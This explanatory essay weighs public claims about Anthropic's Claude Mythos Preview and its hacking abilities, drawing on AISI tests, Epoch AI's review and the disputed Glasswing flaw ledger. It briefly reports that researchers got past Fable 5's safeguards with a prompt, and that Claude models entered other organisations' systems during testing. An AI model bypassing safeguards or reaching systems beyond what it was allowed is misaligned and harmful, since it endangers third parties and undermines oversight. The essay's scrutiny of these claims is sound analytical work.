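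Anthropic also gave outsiders a way to check some of its claims later. It published a *hash* of its notes on various undisclosed flaws. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. Changing one character of the document changes the code, and nobody can work out the text from the code. When Anthropic publishes the notes, anyone can confirm that it had already written them in April. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the flaws are serious or trivial.

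### Who believed the announcement, and why

Gary Marcus, the sceptic who had written in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, admitted that he had not been able to use the model. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he bet that it was "probably not as bad as they say". He cited Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and security, and a friend in the field who complained that Anthropic had not made clear what part humans had played or under what conditions the model had found the flaws. These were sensible reasons to wait for more evidence, though Marcus did not treat them as evidence that the model was weak, and they were not. He praised Anthropic's restraint and argued that governments should oversee such releases, whether or not this model was as frightening as it sounded.

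Yann LeCun was more dismissive. NewsX reports that on 9 April he wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". He was accusing Anthropic of fooling itself rather than of lying, so evidence of the company's sincerity would not have answered him. He was replying to AISLE, a start-up that claimed even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. AISLE's test was the sceptics' best evidence, because other people could repeat it. But AISLE already knew which flaws it was looking for, and recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one in a large program.

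Other commentators largely accepted the warning. On launch day, Willison (2026) published *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The next day, Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the project "a consequential cybersecurity breakthrough". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, went furthest, describing the model a few days after the announcement as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth".

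Anthropic had not said that. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, later set out how he had reached it:

1. The model seemed able to find major flaws in every important browser and operating system Anthropic had tried.
2. The best government hackers have similar abilities.
3. With effort, those hackers can break into any ordinary person's or company's devices.
4. So the model, with enough computing time and some human help, probably could too.

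The second step is weak because, as Wiblin came to see, a model might find flaws in all these systems without being able to combine enough of them to break in. He also noted that iPhones are especially hard to attack, and that Anthropic had not published enough to confirm that the model could break into fully updated computers. He withdrew the line and put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50%. He still thought a strong response was justified, because what matters to the public is how capable AI has become, regardless of how much of the progress came from one model.

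The Glasswing partners knew more than the commentators, since they could run the model on their own code. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, though it had found no new kinds of flaw. Amazon's cloud business considered it better than earlier models. The partners had free use of the model and may have wanted to stay on good terms with Anthropic. But when a company says the model found many flaws in its software, it is also admitting something awkward, and its engineers can tell whether the flaws are real because they have to fix them.

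### The British government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own results in April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could do any of these tasks before April 2025.

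The second kind was a simulated attack on a company's network. It had 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment.

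These results gave strong independent support to the claim about exploiting flaws, but they left the claim about defended networks open. The simulated company had no staff watching for intruders and lacked some common security tools. The model started with access to the network and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended business networks once it was inside, and that nobody could yet say how it would do against well-defended ones.

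The test could also have understated the model's abilities, because its results were still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate. If it completed three, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

AISI also seems to have tested an early checkpoint rather than the version Anthropic gave its partners. In May it tested a newer one. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that this version completed the company simulation in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had gone on sale in April, completed the company simulation in three of ten, as often as the early Mythos. Someone who read only the first results could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was withholding a model no better than one OpenAI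 was selling.

### Epoch AI's review

In June, Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It considered finding flaws and exploiting them separately, and reached a different conclusion about each.

For exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and plotted models' scores by date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain. Epoch had no doubt, however, that Mythos Preview was a big advance. It said some people had seen no difference because they had used scores from the early checkpoint, or tests on which both models were already close to the maximum.

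Exploitation had also been Anthropic's biggest worry. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives it as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

Epoch was much less sure about the model's ability to find flaws, because the best models had already mastered every good benchmark. It counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed each month. The total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise does not prove that the model was a leap, because other things had changed too. Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million of free use, and OpenAI had started a programme of its own. May's total was about 3.6 times the 2025 level, so organisations that searched 3.6 times as hard with an older model might have produced the same rise.

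Figures from a single organisation help a little. Wiblin estimated that Mozilla fixed about 25 security flaws in Firefox per month in 2025, and about 65 in February and March 2026, when it had better software for running AI searches and was using Claude Opus 4.6. It fixed 423 in April, using Mythos Preview. Both the software and the new model seem to have contributed to the increase, though Mozilla may also have searched harder in April.

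Comparing models is fairer when each gets the same number of attempts. Anthropic gave each model one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 starting points in about 1,000 open-source projects. Its two previous models each caused between 250 and 275 of the less serious kinds of crash, and Mythos Preview caused 595. If each attempt cost about the same, the new model caused a little more than twice as many of these crashes per dollar. It was also far better at turning crashes into control of the program, which is closer to exploitation. But outsiders have to rely on Anthropic for these figures.

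Other evidence suggests that older models were already good at finding flaws. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, one of its five reports described a real flaw, which was of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model did better than the AI tools he had used before. When AISI tried leading models on its own systems, every one found flaws worth fixing. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

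### General release

Two days before Epoch published its review, Anthropic released two successors. Claude Mythos 5 went only to approved organisations, but anyone could use Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. On the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis (2026) describe Fable 5's extra safeguards, which passed dangerous-looking requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer such models widely once it had better safeguards, so the release did not contradict its warning. The release made the warning easier to test, but only on a model with safeguards. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, researchers at Amazon soon found a prompt that got around these safeguards. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of both models. Anthropic could not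 check every user's nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

The order shows that officials took the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence that they were right, since they may have relied on Anthropic's own warnings. LeCun was as unimpressed as he had been in April. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that he compared the order to banning the printing press.

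By November there had been no obvious disaster. That counts somewhat against the most alarming predictions, particularly because GPT-5.5 had been on sale since April. But Wiblin lists other possible explanations: the safeguards worked, criminals were slow to adopt the models, or victims didn't notice the break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also describes four real incidents during testing, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems because someone had mistakenly connected a test to the internet.

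### The disputed ledger

In May Anthropic began publishing a ledger of the flaws its models had found in open-source software. On 9 November VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, used the ledger to argue that Glasswing had fallen short of the expectations set at its launch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings but marked only 217 as fixed, and had added just 15 fixes since September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeated the criticism and noted that Anthropic had not yet responded.

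The numbers are accurate, but they do not measure the same things. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on its public dashboard on 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models had found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms judged to be real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
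| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 629 |

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that 217 is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed", while 629 is the number of flaws for which maintainers had released a patch. The two counts also grew at different rates. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 entries marked "fixed" and 421 patches on the dashboard, so over the next two months maintainers released 208 more patches while VulnCheck counted 15 more fixes.

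The share of flaws fixed also depends on the total used. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of everything the models flagged, but maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about. The 629 patches are 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, up from 6% in May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596, according to the figures copied by Openwall (2026). Even 12% is low for a project meant to repair software before attackers strike, but it mainly reflects how fast people can check and fix flaws, so it is poor evidence of how well the model finds them.

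VulnCheck also doubted Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings were real. That figure covers only the 6,376 findings that the outside firms reviewed, or 17% of the total, and it includes flaws that someone else had already reported. The ledger lists 1,654 findings as duplicates. Even if all of them were in the reviewed group, about 68% of that group would still be both real and new, by the firms' judgement. Because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings, neither percentage is a reliable estimate for the other 31,590.

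Duplicates made up 36% of the entries that Anthropic added between September and November. A duplicate is normally a real flaw, but somebody else could find it too, which fits Epoch's view that Mythos Preview was not unique in this respect.

Garrity's strongest criticism concerns severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Anthropic's contractors had agreed with the model far more often in April. Maintainers know their own software best, though they may be reluctant to call its flaws serious. If they are right, and about half of the 6,009 confirmed flaws are serious, Anthropic has still found about 3,000 serious ones. However, several Claude models found them over a year, so this does not confirm that Mythos Preview alone had found thousands by April.

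Anthropic has also left much of the checking to maintainers. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every report. Poireault reports that Stenberg received 45 reports about curl, and VulnCheck adds that he had rejected 19 of the 25 he had finished assessing. Curl is an unusually hard test because other tools have already found most of its flaws. But a maintainer who rejects three in four reports may reasonably feel that the model mostly creates extra work.

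VulnCheck's last argument was that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly recorded flaws it credited to Anthropic. This count provides almost no evidence about danger, because attackers would rarely use the flaws if they were trivial, or if they were serious but Anthropic had reported them in time for people to fix them.

The ledger also omits any flaws the partners found in their own products. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) gives Anthropic's figure of more than 10,000 such flaws by early June, which outsiders cannot check. The critics have commercial interests too. VulnCheck ended its analysis with an advertisement for its products, as KIberblick noted, and KIberblick runs a rival AI service for finding flaws.

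### Three policies compared

An outsider in April could have believed everything Anthropic said or implied, dismissed it all as hype, or judged each claim separately. The table gives illustrative probabilities for each policy. The probabilities for the third use only evidence available in April. Anyone could check the fixed flaws, which justified high confidence in the first claim. The second claim rested on Anthropic's private figures and AISI's first test, and there was very little evidence for the last two.

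| Claim | Full deference | Full dismissal | Claim by claim | What was known by November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds many real and serious flaws | 95% | 10% | 85% | True, though maintainers rated fewer of them as serious |
| Exploits flaws far better than earlier models | 95% | 10% | 70% | True, by about seven months of progress |
| Can break into well-defended networks | 95% | 10% | 50% | Open |
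| Would endanger the public if anyone could use it freely | 95% | 10% | 50% | Open |

Full deference did best on the two settled claims, with a Brier score of 0.003 (lower is better), against 0.06 for judging claim by claim and 0.81 for full dismissal. The sceptics were right that Anthropic had not proved its case in April, but anyone who concluded that it had no merit was badly wrong.

The ranking could change once someone settles the third claim, that the model can break into well-defended networks. If the claim is true, full deference keeps its score of 0.003 over the three claims (lower is better). If it is false, full deference scores 0.30 and falls behind judging claim by claim, which scores 0.12 either way. Full dismissal comes last in both cases, with 0.81 if the claim is true and 0.54 if it is false. Full deference did well partly because the claims settled so far are the ones on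 which Anthropic's staff were witnesses.

Judging each claim separately took more work, and it would have misled an outsider about where the model had improved most. In April the public evidence was stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them, but exploitation turned out to be the clearer improvement. An outsider who trusted AISI's first results would also have underrated the model until the institute tested a newer checkpoint in May.

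For many decisions, it hardly mattered whether outsiders deferred to insiders or judged each claim separately. AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control who can use their systems and keep good logs. Both approaches gave a hospital a new reason to follow this advice, while dismissing the claims entirely did not. A hospital that followed it in April would have been safer from ordinary criminals even if Mythos Preview had not existed.

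Of the two open claims, the one about defended networks should be easier to settle, because AISI said in April that it planned to test models on simulated networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond to attacks. The claim about public danger is harder to settle because Anthropic never released Mythos Preview without restrictions, so nobody can observe what would have happened if it had.
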